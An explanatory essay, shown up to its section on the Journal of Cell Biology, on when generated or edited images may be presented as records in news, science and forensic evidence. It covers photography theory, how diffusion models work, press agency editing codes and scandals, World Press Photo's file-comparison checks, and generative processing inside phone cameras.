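# Honesty norms for generated images in news, science and evidence

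## What an image used as a record claims

News organisations, scientific journals and forensic laboratories all depend on images that serve as records. A record is an image that someone offers as a trace of something that was in front of a camera or an instrument, such as a street after an explosion, cells on a microscope slide or a shoeprint on a kitchen floor. Each of these communities has rules about what people may do to such an image before they show it to others, and the core of those rules predates AI image generators, which produce convincing photographs from typed descriptions. Generators have made it easy to create a false record, which is a generated or altered image that people would take for a record but that shows something that did not happen or does not exist. Honesty norms for generated images concern when people and AI systems may make such images, how they should mark them,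 and who is responsible for the result.

The three communities use images to prove different things. News photographers show the public that an event took place and roughly how it looked to someone standing there. A false news picture misleads readers, wrongs the people in it, and makes the next genuine picture easier to dismiss. Mark E. Johnson, who teaches photojournalism, sees an existential threat to journalism in the possibility that the public will stop trusting anything it sees. Scientists publish micrographs, scans and photographs of gels (slabs in which molecules separate into bands) as data, so readers can check the conclusions against them. When a picture is false, other laboratories waste money building on it, and in medicine the error can affect patients.

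Forensic examiners use surveillance frames, fingerprints and photographs of injuries to help police and courts establish who did what. A false image can lead a court to convict an innocent person or free a guilty one. People also use pictures as evidence in smaller disputes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of how well people and AI models detect synthetic legal evidence, cites reports of customers who allegedly sent in AI-altered photographs of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds, while the platforms said they could not tell whether AI had made the pictures. It also cites a California court that rejected a generated video of a supposed witness and imposed sanctions for its submission.

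### Why people trust a photograph

A camera's sensor records how much light from the scene reaches each point on it. The photographer's beliefs about the scene can affect where they point the camera and when they press the button, but have no further effect on the pixels. If the photographer doesn't notice a man on a bridge, he still appears in the picture, whereas a painter who didn't notice him would leave him out.

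In *Transparent Pictures*, the philosopher Kendall Walton (1984) used this difference to argue that photographs are transparent, so that a person who looks at a photograph of a dead relative literally sees the relative. His main reason is that if the relative had been smiling, the photograph would have shown a smile, whatever the photographer thought. A realistic painting may also vary with its subject, but only through the painter's beliefs.

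Few philosophers accept that people literally see through photographs. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll objected that ordinary seeing tells viewers where an object is relative to their own bodies, and a photograph does not. Walton replied with the example of a carnation seen through a long chain of mirrors. The viewer has no idea where the flower is, yet everyone in the debate agrees that mirrors let people see things. In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin defend a version of the objection that does not depend on the viewer's beliefs. They argue that seeing requires a process that carries information about where the object is relative to the viewer, even if the viewer cannot interpret it. The mirrors meet this requirement because the image in the last one changes when the carnation moves. A photograph does not, because its image stays the same when someone carries it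 across the room.

The objection defeats the claim about seeing but does not undermine the evidential value of photographs. Cohen and Meskin agree that photographs carry information about how things looked, and they think photographs are useful precisely because they do so without requiring the viewer to be near the object. They add that some paintings are just as accurate as photographs, but viewers do not treat them as evidence. Viewers sort a picture into a familiar type, largely by how it looks, and trust it as much as they trust the type. People believe that photographs as a type are informative. That belief rests on the history of how people have made and used photographs, and Cohen and Meskin call it contingent. Viewers therefore class a generated picture that looks like a photograph with photographs and trust it as much, whether or not any light from the scene ever reached a sensor.

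### How an image generator produces pixels

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. A common version, flow matching, starts with a large collection of existing pictures. The training program takes one picture, x, and a field of random noise of the same size, ε. It picks a number t between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

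xₜ = (1 − t)ε + tx

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean picture. A neural network receives the blend and the value of t and predicts x − ε, the change from this noise to this picture. The program measures the squared error, adjusts the network slightly to reduce it, and repeats this with other pictures and other noise. In systems that take prompts, the network also receives a description of the picture, so it learns which changes go with which words. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the same scheme with time running the other way and includes this extra input.

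The program makes a new picture by starting with fresh noise and changing it in small steps. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, describes a procedure with N steps. At each step, the network predicts a change and the program adds 1/N of it to the current image.

A half-noisy image could have come from many different originals. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains that the best possible network predicts the average of all the changes compatible with its input. The finished pictures are not blurry averages, because each step narrows the range of compatible originals. The same paper states that the goal is to produce new samples that follow the same distribution as the training data. The procedure does not check these samples against any place, date or event.

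If someone asks for a flooded stone bridge, the generated image will probably have brown water and debris against the piers, because pictures of flooded bridges tend to have them. The image is fair evidence of what such pictures typically look like, though only roughly, because developers often train their models further towards what users prefer. It is not evidence that any bridge flooded. Two photographs of one real bridge would have to agree on the number of arches, but running the same prompt with new random noise can change the number, and there is no fact about which number is right.

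A generated picture can have a causal connection to real things. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, tested Walton's idea by asking a generator for a historically accurate portrait of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat. The face was recognisably Lincoln's and did not depend on what Magnus believed about Lincoln's face. Magnus argues that if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the training photographs would have shown it and the generated nose would have looked different too. The picture therefore passes the counterfactual test, as photographs do. Magnus argues that it differs from a photograph in the kinds of mistake that can occur. A person looking at a photograph may confuse a house with a barn because they look alike. A generator that works from text can also go wrong over spelling. When Magnus misspelled the name as "Ehbruham Lynkon", the face no longer looked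 much like Lincoln's.

Magnus's first picture also shows a plainer difference. The hat came out as a sort of pom-pom on the back of the head, and nothing Lincoln ever wore caused it. The counterfactual test applies to each feature separately, but a record usually has to prove a combination, such as that a particular man wore a particular hat on a particular day. A generator can take each part from real photographs without having any source for the combination.

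That gap matters more as generators take in more real material. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) review the models available in October 2026 and report that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent across pictures. Some models also search the web for accurate landmarks or weather before they generate an image. A generated picture can therefore show a real street sign in an incident that never happened, and several such pictures can agree because they share the same references. Wu and colleagues conclude that this agreement is weak corroboration, and that anyone checking a picture has to judge the accuracy of its background separately from whether the event happened.

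### Where the claim comes from

Suppose a photorealistic picture shows floodwater over the parapet of a stone bridge. People can use the same picture to make different claims. If a town engineer prints it in a planning document as an artist's impression of a severe flood, the engineer is claiming that the river could rise this high, and is wrong if the flood calculations put the water a metre lower. If the owner of a café beside the bridge attaches it to an insurance claim for 14 March, the owner is claiming that the water reached this height beside the café on that day. If a news site runs it with the town's name, the hour and a photographer's credit, the site is claiming that a photographer was there and that the camera recorded this scene.

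If the picture came from a generator, the engineer has done nothing dishonest, the café owner is attempting fraud, and the news site has published a false record. The news site's claim is false even if the river did flood that night, because the trunk and the height of the water in the picture came from the generator.

A genuine photograph can have much the same problem. Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023), in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, distinguish what a picture depicts from its target, the scene it is supposed to be about, and argue that a presenter can be indirect about either. This explains how someone can make a false assertion with an accurate, unedited picture, and why showing last year's photograph of the flooded bridge on tonight's news seems dubious even when the bridge looks the same tonight.

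Philosophers disagree about whether a misleading picture can be a lie, because many definitions of lying require the liar to say something. *How pictures can lie* (2019), Emanuel Viebahn's post on Oxford University Press' blog, discusses the front page of *The Mirror* of 9 August 1997, which showed a photograph edited so that Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed appeared to be facing each other and about to kiss. Fayed had been facing another way. Viebahn argues that someone who dodges a question with a true but misleading remark can later deny having claimed anything false, whereas *The Mirror* could not plausibly have denied claiming that the two were about to kiss. He therefore defines lying as intentionally committing oneself to something one believes false, with or without words. *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies* (Viebahn and Wiegmann, 2023) reports an experiment with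 623 participants in which laypeople applied the word "lie" to pictures, which seems to support his definition. On this view, whoever presents the picture makes the commitment, so an inquiry into its honesty has to cover how it was presented as well as the file.

The documentary film maker Errol Morris goes further. In a passage that Boing Boing (2008) reproduced, he wrote that anyone who wants to trick people with a photograph need only change the caption, and he cited the muddy aerial photographs of Iraqi buildings that Colin Powell presented to the United Nations in 2003. His claim that a photograph without caption or context is "virtually meaningless", reported in Popular Photography's *When Do Photos Lie?* (2007), is too strong, because an uncaptioned photograph of a flooded bridge still carries information about the bridge, and viewers start forming beliefs before they read a caption.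 A commentary from the radio station WEKU (2011) describes the process better: people see what a picture shows because they usually already know what someone is using it to show, from the article, the caption or the conventions of a wedding album. Style is one of those conventions. The engineer's picture looks like a photograph, so without its caption someone could pass it off as a news photograph, which would not be possible with a watercolour.

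Pictures of a flood in Nepal on 26 August 2026 showed several of these variations within days. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced a pair of generated before-and-after pictures of a ruined town. A Facebook post presented them with a prayer for Nepal and no place name, while an Instagram post identified the town as Trishuli Bazaar, a real place that the flood had hit. The fact-checkers compared the pictures with Trishuli Bazaar and found that the terrain did not match. They had no location to check for the Facebook post, though its readers would almost certainly have assumed that the pictures showed Nepal. A second Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) examined a generated video of a bridge collapsing into the floodwater. The outlet also identified a supposed Nepal rescue video as footage from the Congo in 2023, an example of the older practice of changing the caption.

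In Britain in December 2025, a generated image that appeared to show damage to a bridge in Lancaster led to the cancellation of trains. In *Railways*, a written parliamentary answer, the transport minister Lord Hendy (2025) said that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, had treated the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Staff slow or stop the trains and inspect the site, while others check driver reports and CCTV. This is close to the philosopher Regina Rini's suggestion that photographs may already have declined from a kind of perception to a kind of testimony, only as reliable as the person presenting them is honest. Magnus resists this suggestion, arguing that a viewer may have to take someone's word that a picture is a photograph, but if it is one, the viewer needs nobody's word for what it shows and can in principle investigate where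 it came from. Both can be right about different pictures. Network Rail's policy is sensible for an image from a stranger, but an image with a documented history can still do what Walton thought photographs do. Much of what the three communities require of their members helps keep that history intact.

### Recording, adjusting, reconstructing, inventing

The rules in news, science and evidence all distinguish roughly four things people do to images, though the names vary. A camera records when it captures light from a flooded bridge as pixels. Adjusting changes how the recording looks. For example, the photographer might lighten the shadow under the arches to make the waterline visible. A tonal adjustment like this changes brightness, contrast or colour without adding, moving or removing anything in the scene. Reconstructing happens afterwards, as when an engineer who was not there uses a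 river gauge and the mud on the walls to draw how high the water stood at three in the morning. Inventing adds something to an image that has no source in the event, whether a generator produces a whole bridge or an editor pastes a single tree trunk against the pier.

None of the four acts is dishonest in itself. It is dishonest to present the product of one as the product of another, as the café owner did with an invented picture and *The Mirror* did with an edited recording. When the maker of an invented picture presents it as an illustration, to explain or evoke something, they aren't claiming that it is a record.

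These categories can be hard to separate. Darkening a corner enough hides whatever was in it, even though nobody has removed anything. In generative enhancement, a model sharpens or enlarges an image by filling in detail it has learned to expect. By the account of sampling above, this is inventing, although it feels like adjusting to the person using the tool. If a model makes a blurred number plate legible, the new characters may reflect number plates in general more than the plate on that car. Reconstruction has a similar problem when a generator draws the image. The waterline may come from the gauge while the clouds, the trunk and the broken railing come from the training data, and viewers cannot tell them apart when the whole image is photorealistic. According to Wu and colleagues, Google withdrew an image-generation tool from Google Earth in 2026 after misleading reconstructions spread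 from its mapping interface.

One solution is to accept only unaltered images as records. Johnson takes this view of news, defining a photograph as light that bounced off a moment in time. After any alteration, addition or subtraction, in this view, the result is an illustration or a work of art. The definition is simple and hard to game, but read literally, it would make the bridge picture an illustration as soon as the photographer lightened the shadow under the arches. Photographers, scientists and forensic examiners all make such changes to images they offer as records. Their codes accept some adjustment but differ over how much, and over what the person making it must keep or disclose.

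## What news photographers may and may not change

Nearly all news organisations have some version of the rule that photographers may adjust tones within limits but may not alter content. A photographer covering a flooded bridge for a news agency, for example, may lighten the shadow under the arches before sending the picture to an editor, but may not remove a tree trunk from the water, even if it spoils the composition and has nothing to do with the story. These organisations also forbid photographers to stage a scene and present it as something they came across.

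World Press Photo, the Amsterdam foundation that runs the best-known contest in news photography, had told entrants since 2009 that they could retouch only within the industry's accepted standards, but nobody had checked whether such standards existed. For the foundation, Campbell (2014), in *The Integrity of the Image*, approached 95 photo editors, agency staff and forensic experts, and 45 people in 15 countries answered. Few organisations outside North America could show him a written policy, and most relied on habit and the convictions of whoever ran the photo desk. Yet every respondent accepted minor adjustment and rejected adding or removing content in news pictures. The sample is small, and editors who alter pictures freely had little reason to reply. Still, agreement among people working in Nigeria, Japan, Argentina and Russia suggests that the rule is not only an American custom.

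### How the codes differ

The Associated Press, in *Telling the Story*, lets its photographers crop a picture, convert it to black and white, and dodge and burn (lighten or darken one area). They may also make normal changes to tone and colour, but only those "minimally necessary for clear and accurate reproduction". They may not change contrast or colour enough to substantially alter the scene, and they may not blur a background or darken it until it disappears. The AP also forbids removing red-eye. The picture agency Getty allows this, according to The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited*, but prohibits "extreme" adjustments of colour or light.

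In *Standards & Values*, Reuters tells its journalists to do nothing that would "add to or detract from the reality of images" and warns that they could lose their jobs for it. The agency's Photoshop instructions, which the Polish photography site Fotoferia reproduces, begin with "no additions or deletions". They also forbid manipulating tone and colour "to disguise elements of an image", so a photographer may not darken part of a picture until an object in it can no longer be seen.

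The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American professional body, has worded its rule in two ways. In a statement reprinted in RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, it called altering editorial content "in any degree" a breach. The version of its code of ethics on CUNY's *Photo Ethics* page forbids members to manipulate images in any way that "can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects".

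The choice between these wordings matters when a change looks harmless. Removing the trunk would probably mislead nobody about the flood, so a photographer could defend it under the NPPA's code but not under the rules of the AP or Reuters. A good argument for the flat ban is that a photographer on deadline cannot know what people will later want to learn from the picture. If the bridge collapses the next day, engineers may want to know whether a trunk had been pressing against the pier.

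The codes also differ on staging. The NPPA tells photographers not to intentionally influence events while photographing them. World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* allows posed portraits, and re-enactments that serve a clear purpose in the story, but the caption must disclose any direction the photographer gave. Asking people to repeat what they were doing before the photographer arrived counts as recreating a scene, so a photographer who sent the café owner back into the water to wade out again would have to tell the reader. Reuters has also called for disclosure when other people arrange the scene. It told photographers to state in captions when officials had escorted them or when they were on an organised tour, according to Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers*.

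### The scandals behind the rules

In February 1982, *National Geographic* put the pyramids of Giza on its cover. Gordon Gahan had taken a horizontal photograph of camel riders passing in front of them, and the magazine's staff used an early digital system to move one pyramid closer to another to fit the picture to a vertical page. The editor, Wilbur Garrett, argued that the effect was the same as retroactively moving the photographer a little to one side. But if Gahan had stood elsewhere, the riders would also have shifted against the pyramids, and the cover combined a foreground from one position with a background from another. Tom Kennedy, who later became director of photography, said that the magazine no longer moved elements of a photograph for graphic effect.

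By the end of the decade, newspapers were replacing chemical darkrooms with computers, and any photo desk could use the technique. The AP declared in a memorandum, reprinted in Nieman Reports' *Photojournalism Dead?*, that its staff would never change the content of a photograph. The NPPA approved its own statement in November 1990 and added it to its bylaws in June 1995, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. The reason the NPPA gave in the statement was that the new technology made alterations virtually undetectable.

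*Time* magazine's cover of 27 June 1994 exposed a gap in rules that cover only adding or removing parts of a picture. Police in Los Angeles had arrested O. J. Simpson, a famous former American football player, on suspicion of murder. *Time* gave the police photograph to the illustrator Matt Mahurin, who darkened Simpson's face. Readers could see the change because *Newsweek* ran the same photograph unaltered on its cover that week, and the two magazines sat side by side on newsstands. Critics accused *Time* of making a Black suspect look more menacing. The managing editor, James Gaines, replied that neither the magazine nor the artist had intended any racial implication. *Time* had credited the picture as a photo-illustration, but on an inside page where few people who saw the cover would have looked.

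Campbell lists similar cases. In 1997 a Swiss tabloid recoloured a pool of water at the site of the Luxor massacre to look like a stream of blood. In 2006 *The Charlotte Observer* fired Patrick Schneider for turning the brownish sky behind a fireman bright orange. A ban on adding and removing elements would miss this kind of deception, but the AP's limit on changes in density, contrast and colour covers it.

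On 31 March 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* published Brian Walski's picture of a British soldier near Basra gesturing to Iraqi civilians while a man carrying a child approached. Walski had merged two frames taken moments apart, because the soldier looked better in one and the man in the other, so the picture showed an arrangement that never occurred. An employee of the *Hartford Courant*, which had also used the picture, noticed that some of the people in the background appeared twice. The *Los Angeles Times* fired Walski and published both frames alongside the composite.

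In August 2006, Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer for Reuters, used Photoshop's cloning tool to thicken the smoke in a picture of Beirut after an Israeli air strike. The tool copies pixels from one part of an image to another, so the plumes repeated, and bloggers soon pointed this out. Reuters withdrew the picture, found that Hajj had also duplicated flares falling from an Israeli jet in another picture, and removed all of his work from sale. The following year Reuters' editor-in-chief, David Schlesinger, published the company's Photoshop rules, as Johnson noted in *Reuters on Photoshop Usage*.

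The Reuters rules were unusually specific. In a statement that CBS News carried, Reuters allowed its staff to use the cloning tool only to remove dust, with "zero tolerance" for any other use. It also banned the airbrush, brush and paint tools, automatic levels, selective sharpening, and sharpening or saturation inside the camera, according to Reviewed, and arranged for Adobe professionals to train its editors. An editor can enforce a list of tools more easily than a phrase like "minimally necessary", but the list can become outdated as software changes. Campbell found that by 2014 the Reuters list still did not mention Content-Aware Fill, a Photoshop feature that removes an object and fills the hole to match its surroundings.

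In January 2014 the AP stopped working with Narciso Contreras over a much smaller change. Contreras, who had shared in a Pulitzer Prize for the agency's coverage of the war in Syria, admitted that he had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a rebel fighter. The AP also took all his pictures out of its public archive. In a column that the Canadian Journalism Foundation republished, the public editor of the *Toronto Star* reported that some people found this too harsh because the camera had no bearing on the picture's meaning, but she called the agency's openness a model for other organisations.

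Her defence of the dismissal is persuasive. Campbell's respondents told him that publications buying from agencies generally leave ethical checks to the agency, so one known alteration weakens the assurance they are paying for. The case for removing Contreras's other pictures from the archive is much weaker, because the AP had reviewed them and found no other alteration. It withdrew hundreds of reliable records of a war to punish the man who made them.

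The agencies later applied the same standard to a picture their own photographers had not taken. On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. The AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Getty distributed it, then told clients to stop using it after people noticed flaws such as a misaligned sleeve on Princess Charlotte's cardigan. The next day the Princess apologised and said she had been experimenting with editing. AFP's global news director later said that the agency no longer regarded the palace as a trusted source. The Conversation pointed out that the withdrawal meant only that the editing went beyond what the agencies accept, not that the photograph was fake or made by AI, as many viewers concluded.

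### Checking a picture against the camera's file

In most of these cases, somebody happened to notice a flaw or had another copy of the picture. World Press Photo set up a procedure that does not depend on such luck. In 2010 it disqualified Stepan Rudik for removing a small detail from a photograph, but did not object to his heavy toning and darkened edges. In 2014 it began requiring camera files for all entries in the late stages of the contest. In 2015 it excluded about a fifth of the entries that had reached the second-to-last round, up from 8 per cent in 2014. Some photographers had removed small objects, and others had toned their pictures so heavily that parts of the scene vanished. The foundation consulted the profession throughout 2015 and revised its rules for the 2016 contest. Those rules still apply, according to its *Why manipulation matters*.

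The procedure starts when the organisers ask the remaining entrants for the files that their cameras recorded. World Press Photo asks for only one frame per picture if it is a RAW file, which holds the sensor data before any software has turned it into a finished picture. If the camera saved a JPEG, a compressed image, the photographer must send at least seven frames: the entry, the three before it and the three after it. Phone users must email the same sequence directly from the phone, and film photographers must supply unedited scans and a contact sheet. Anyone who fails to provide the files is eliminated. The longer sequence is presumably required because a JPEG is easy to edit and save again. If a trunk lies against the pier in six frames but is missing from the seventh, the difference would suggest that the photographer may have edited the picture.

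Two independent analysts then compare each entry with its original. World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* describes how they open both in Photoshop as layers, resize and align them, and switch back and forth. They also use blending modes, which combine the layers mathematically. The "difference" mode, for example, subtracts one image from the other, so identical areas turn black. Ordinary toning leaves a faint difference over much of the picture, whereas a missing trunk leaves a difference in the shape of a trunk. The analysts work at full size, with one image pixel to each screen pixel, because small changes disappear at reduced size.

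To check the toning, they compare histograms, charts of how many pixels have each level of brightness. Suppose the shadow under the arches has values between 8 and 30, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the photographer adds 40 to each value, the shadow lightens to between 48 and 70, and no detail is lost because subtracting 40 restores the original values. If the photographer subtracts 40 instead, every value falls below zero and the software records them all as 0. The waterline and the stones become the same black, and nobody can recover them from the entry. The entry's histogram then has a tall spike at 0 that the original's lacks.

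If the analysts find that a photographer has added, rearranged, reversed, distorted or removed people or objects, the organisers exclude the picture and all the photographer's other entries. If the analysts find a large change of hue, or toning that has hidden information, they show the picture to the global jury of seven, which decides whether the entry stays. When the jury excludes one picture from a story for its toning, the others can still compete as single photographs if the photographer took them in the contest year.

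World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* makes two exceptions to the ban on altering content. Photographers may remove sensor dust or scratches on scanned film, and they may crop out distracting details. They may not clone away an object at the edge that a crop cannot reach. For example, a photographer may crop out a tree trunk at the side of a river scene but may not paint water over it. Every viewer knows that a photograph has edges and that things lay beyond them, but a viewer who sees water in place of the trunk has no sign that anything was removed.

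Comparing files cannot reveal a staged scene or a false caption, so an outside research team also checks the winners' names, dates, places and events. A genuine camera file also doesn't prove that the camera was pointed at the scene. Campbell describes a trick in which someone alters a picture, displays it on a high-resolution monitor and photographs the monitor, which produces a genuine camera file of a fake picture. Forensic researchers have been developing tests for such copies, and a sequence of frames makes the trick harder, but neither rules it out completely.

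### How much toning is too much

The procedure cleared Paul Hansen, who won the World Press Photo of the Year for a picture of men carrying two dead children through an alley in Gaza City. The light looked so dramatic that critics suspected him of combining several photographs. Hansen gave the organisers his RAW file in 2013, and independent experts examined it. He had processed the same file three times with different settings and stacked the results, according to Popular Photography's *Experts Confirm "Integrity" of 2013 World Press Photo Award Winner*. The investigators found retouching of colour and tone, overall and in particular areas, but no evidence of significant manipulation or compositing, The Local reported. Hansen kept the prize. Critics who objected to the light itself remained dissatisfied, because the investigation showed that he had added nothing to the scene but not that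 the alley had looked the way it did in the picture.

None of Campbell's respondents could say where minor adjustment ends. Many appealed to what photographers used to do in a darkroom. Campbell rightly rejects that test, since skilled printers could fake almost anything in a darkroom, and could even add people who weren't in the original scene. In Nieman Reports' *Detecting the Truth in Photos*, the AP concedes that words cannot cover every nuance of tone and that its staff also need training.

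World Press Photo's main test for toning is whether it hides information. Analysts can apply this test fairly precisely, as the example of the dark arches shows, but it would not have caught everything wrong with the *Time* cover. An illustrator can darken a man's face considerably without turning any of it solid black. Every feature remains visible and the hue may barely change, yet he looks different in a way that matters to people who will judge him. The AP's test, whether the change substantially alters the original scene, would fit that case better, but it is much harder to apply consistently because two editors can look at the same histogram and disagree.

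Campbell proposes asking what a picture is for instead of whether it mirrors reality. This question helps editors decide which tonal changes matter. In a flood picture, the brightness of the sky affects what readers infer about the time of day and the weather. In a picture of an assault, the redness of a bruise affects what they infer about the force of the blow. An editor can reasonably demand more restraint with the bruise than with the sky. But asking what a picture is for cannot replace comparing it with the camera's file, because the editor still needs that file to find out how red the bruise was before editing.

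### Generative fill, upscaling and noise

News organisations had little to add to their rules on content when image generators arrived, because their bans on adding elements to photographs applied whatever tool was used. In 2023 the Associated Press said its staff may not use generative AI to add or subtract any elements of a photograph. It also promised not to transmit generated images that it knew or suspected to be false depictions of reality, Poynter (2023) reported. The AP has since revised its AI guidance but still holds its journalists responsible for the accuracy of what they share, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. Smaller newsrooms vary more. The journalism institute Poynter offers them a toolkit for writing their own policies, with guidelines that put accuracy before aesthetics and rule out manipulating real people and events.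 Poynter (2025) expected some newsrooms to ban AI in image-making altogether and others to permit it with disclosure, for instance for labelled illustrations.

In 2023, World Press Photo planned to admit AI-generated images to its Open Format category, which accepted collages and other mixed work. Photographers protested, and within days the foundation excluded both generated images and generative fill, which replaces a selected area with newly generated content (PetaPixel, *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash*, 2023). The contest no longer has that category.

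World Press Photo's rules for 2026 are more detailed than those of most newsrooms. Entrants must make every photograph with a camera, and any use of generative fill disqualifies the entry automatically. The rules also ban all AI enlarging tools, including Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI, because they introduce new information to enlarge and sharpen a picture. Entrants may make limited use of AI tools that reduce noise, adjust colour and contrast automatically, or select an object for local adjustment. These tools must not change the picture significantly as a whole, add information to it or remove information that the camera captured. The organisers and the global jury decide how much change is allowed.

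Removing noise and enlarging are more alike than the rule implies. A program that cleans up a grainy shadow estimates what the camera would have recorded with more light, and one that enlarges a picture estimates what a sharper lens would have recorded. How much either program invents depends largely on its training. A network trained only to minimise its average error tends to blur ambiguous areas, while one also trained to make pictures look convincing tends to fill them with plausible detail. A noise reducer trained the second way could therefore do more damage than an enlarger trained the first way. But contest organisers can't easily find out how a commercial tool was trained, so naming tools may be the best they can do.

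The foundation accepts phone photographs only if the entrant used the standard shooting mode. It requires each picture to come from a single exposure, so it rejects portrait mode, creative lighting effects, panoramas and HDR, which combines several exposures to show detail in both bright and dark areas. But many recent phones also merge exposures in their standard mode, without notifying the user. A photographer can therefore follow the rule on shooting modes and still submit a picture made from several exposures.

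### Cameras that generate detail

Even an ordinary digital camera computes much of the picture. Its sensor measures only the intensity of light, so manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, and each point records one colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring points. If the four nearest green readings are 38, 42, 44 and 36, for instance, it may assign their average, 40, to the point between them. Two-thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are estimates. Campbell concludes that digital photography has no original image, and that the idea of objectivity is no longer tenable.

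That goes too far, because the software that produced the value of 40 used light from the same scene, recorded at neighbouring points on the sensor. It can blur a fine edge or give it a false colour, but it has no store of other people's photographs from which to supply a missing letter. A RAW file can't be viewed directly as a picture, but it holds a fixed set of measurements that World Press Photo's analysts can check an entry against.

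Generative processing inside the camera is a more serious problem. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Toronto and Samsung, reports that phone makers have begun to put generative models into the image signal processor, the hardware that turns sensor data into a photograph. The risk is greatest with digital zoom and in poor light, where the sensor captures too little detail. Most of what the models add is harmless texture, but in the researchers' tests, enlargement changed the characters "GQB" on a number plate to "608" and turned a person's brown eyes green. In a photograph of distant text, "mail" became "mall". Brightening a dark scene made a QR code unreadable.

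A photographer who submitted such a picture would have altered nothing, and the analysts would find no difference between the entry and the camera's file. All the codes described above regulate what people do after the camera has produced an image, so the picture would break none of them. The photographer may not even know there is anything to disclose.

Masud and colleagues propose that the phone should store a way back. At the moment of capture, the processor briefly holds the image as it was before the generative step (x) as well as the finished photograph (y). Sending both would take a lot of space, so the phone instead trains a tiny neural network to predict the difference between them. One part of the network, the encoder Φ, summarises the finished photograph around each pixel. The other part, the decoder Θ, takes that summary and the pixel's position p and predicts what the generative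 step added. Subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of the earlier image:

x̂ = y − Θ(p, Φ(y))

The researchers train both parts in advance on pairs of images. For each new photograph, the phone would adjust only the decoder, comparing the decoder's estimate with x while x is still available. It would then save the whole network in the image file, where it takes up 180 kilobytes. Anyone who received the file could run the network to see what the photograph looked like before the model improved it. The training rewards only closeness to x, not a convincing appearance, so it does little to encourage invented detail.

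The researchers compared this method with a much larger network that estimated the earlier image from the finished photograph alone. They measured error in decibels, where a score 10 points higher means the average squared error is ten times smaller. On ordinary enlarged photographs, the stored network scored 32.96 and the larger one 32.25, which is nearly the same. The gap was wider on enlarged text (31.26 against 27.22) and widest on brightened night scenes (36.34 against 23.04). The night-scene gap makes sense, because nobody can tell from a brightened picture exactly how dark it used to be. The stored information is therefore most useful for text and night scenes, where a wrong estimate could easily mislead a newsroom.

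The experiments do not yet show that a phone could do this. The researchers used public image collections because camera makers rarely release intermediate data from their processors. For ordinary photographs, the "authentic" image in the test was itself produced by an enlarging network, which was trained to minimise error rather than to produce pleasing images. Adjusting the decoder took about three seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card, which is a long time for someone photographing a moving crowd. The paper also leaves open how to prevent tampering with the stored network, which encryption or signed metadata would have to address.

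A photographer with a professional camera can avoid this problem by keeping the RAW file. Passers-by with phones, who take many of the first pictures of a flood or an explosion, usually keep only the processed image. If one of them zoomed in on a sign beside the bridge, a picture editor should ask for the neighbouring frames, because a model that fills in an unclear letter may produce a different one in each frame. Even if the letter is the same in every frame, the editor cannot be sure that it was on the sign.

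## What scientists may and may not change in a figure

Scientists often publish a picture as a measurement. A paper's conclusion may depend on whether one grey stripe is darker than the one beside it, whereas news readers need only a rough idea of how bright the sky was. News editors can therefore argue about how much toning is too much, but scientists can use simple arithmetic to work out which adjustments preserve the comparison between stripes.

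### What a western blot proves

Many disputed figures show western blots, a standard laboratory test for proteins. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug makes cells produce more of a certain protein. As Science Integrity Digest's *Western blots* (2020) explains, they break up treated and untreated cells and add a detergent that unfolds the proteins and gives them a negative charge. They load the samples side by side at the top of a slab of gel and apply an electric current, which pulls the proteins towards the positive pole at the bottom. Short proteins travel faster than long ones, so each sample's proteins spread out by length along a lane. The researchers then transfer the proteins to a thin membrane and add an antibody that binds to the one they are studying. A second antibody binds to the first and carries a label that shows up on film or a digital scanner.

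The finished image usually has one short horizontal band in each lane. The band's position shows the protein's size, and its thickness and darkness indicate the amount. But a band may also be dark because someone loaded more of that sample. To check for this, researchers often probe the same membrane again for a protein such as beta-actin, whose amount in cells should stay the same whatever the experiment. The second row of bands this produces is called the loading control.

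Suppose the darkness of the protein band measures 60 in the untreated lane and 120 in the treated lane. If beta-actin measures 100 in both lanes, the drug appears to have doubled the protein. If beta-actin measures 50 and 100, the treated lane held twice as much material and the drug had no effect, since 60/50 and 120/100 are both 1.2. An author who reuses a beta-actin panel with equal bands from another experiment can therefore make a useless drug look effective without altering the protein bands.

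Bands also bulge, bend and smear, depending on how the researcher loaded the gel and how the equipment ran, and stains and air bubbles leave marks around them. So if two bands match in every detail, one of them is probably a copy.

### The rules of the Journal of Cell Biology

The *Journal of Cell Biology* was one of the first journals to warn about altered figures, in the early 2000s, and it began inspecting images before publication. The Chronicle of Higher Education (2008) reports that Mike Rossner, who ran the journal's publisher, Rockefeller University Press, took up the issue after finding manipulated images by accident. The Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct* presents the press's four basic guidelines as a model, and the press's *Editorial Policies* still apply them.

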